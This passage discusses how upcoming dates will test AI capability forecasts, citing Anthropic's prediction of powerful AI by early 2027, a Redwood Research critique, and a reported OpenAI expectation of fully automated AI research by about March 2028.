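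Some forecasts can soon be tested. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define that prediction precisely enough to test and considers it unlikely to come true. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, Christiano said in September that OpenAI expected AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, or by about March 2028. If companies still need human researchers for their main ideas then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecasts from OpenAI and the AI Futures Project will have been too early. If a company has by then replaced its researchers and is improving its models faster than before, the median dates in the 2040s will be very hard to defend, at least as forecasts of capability.
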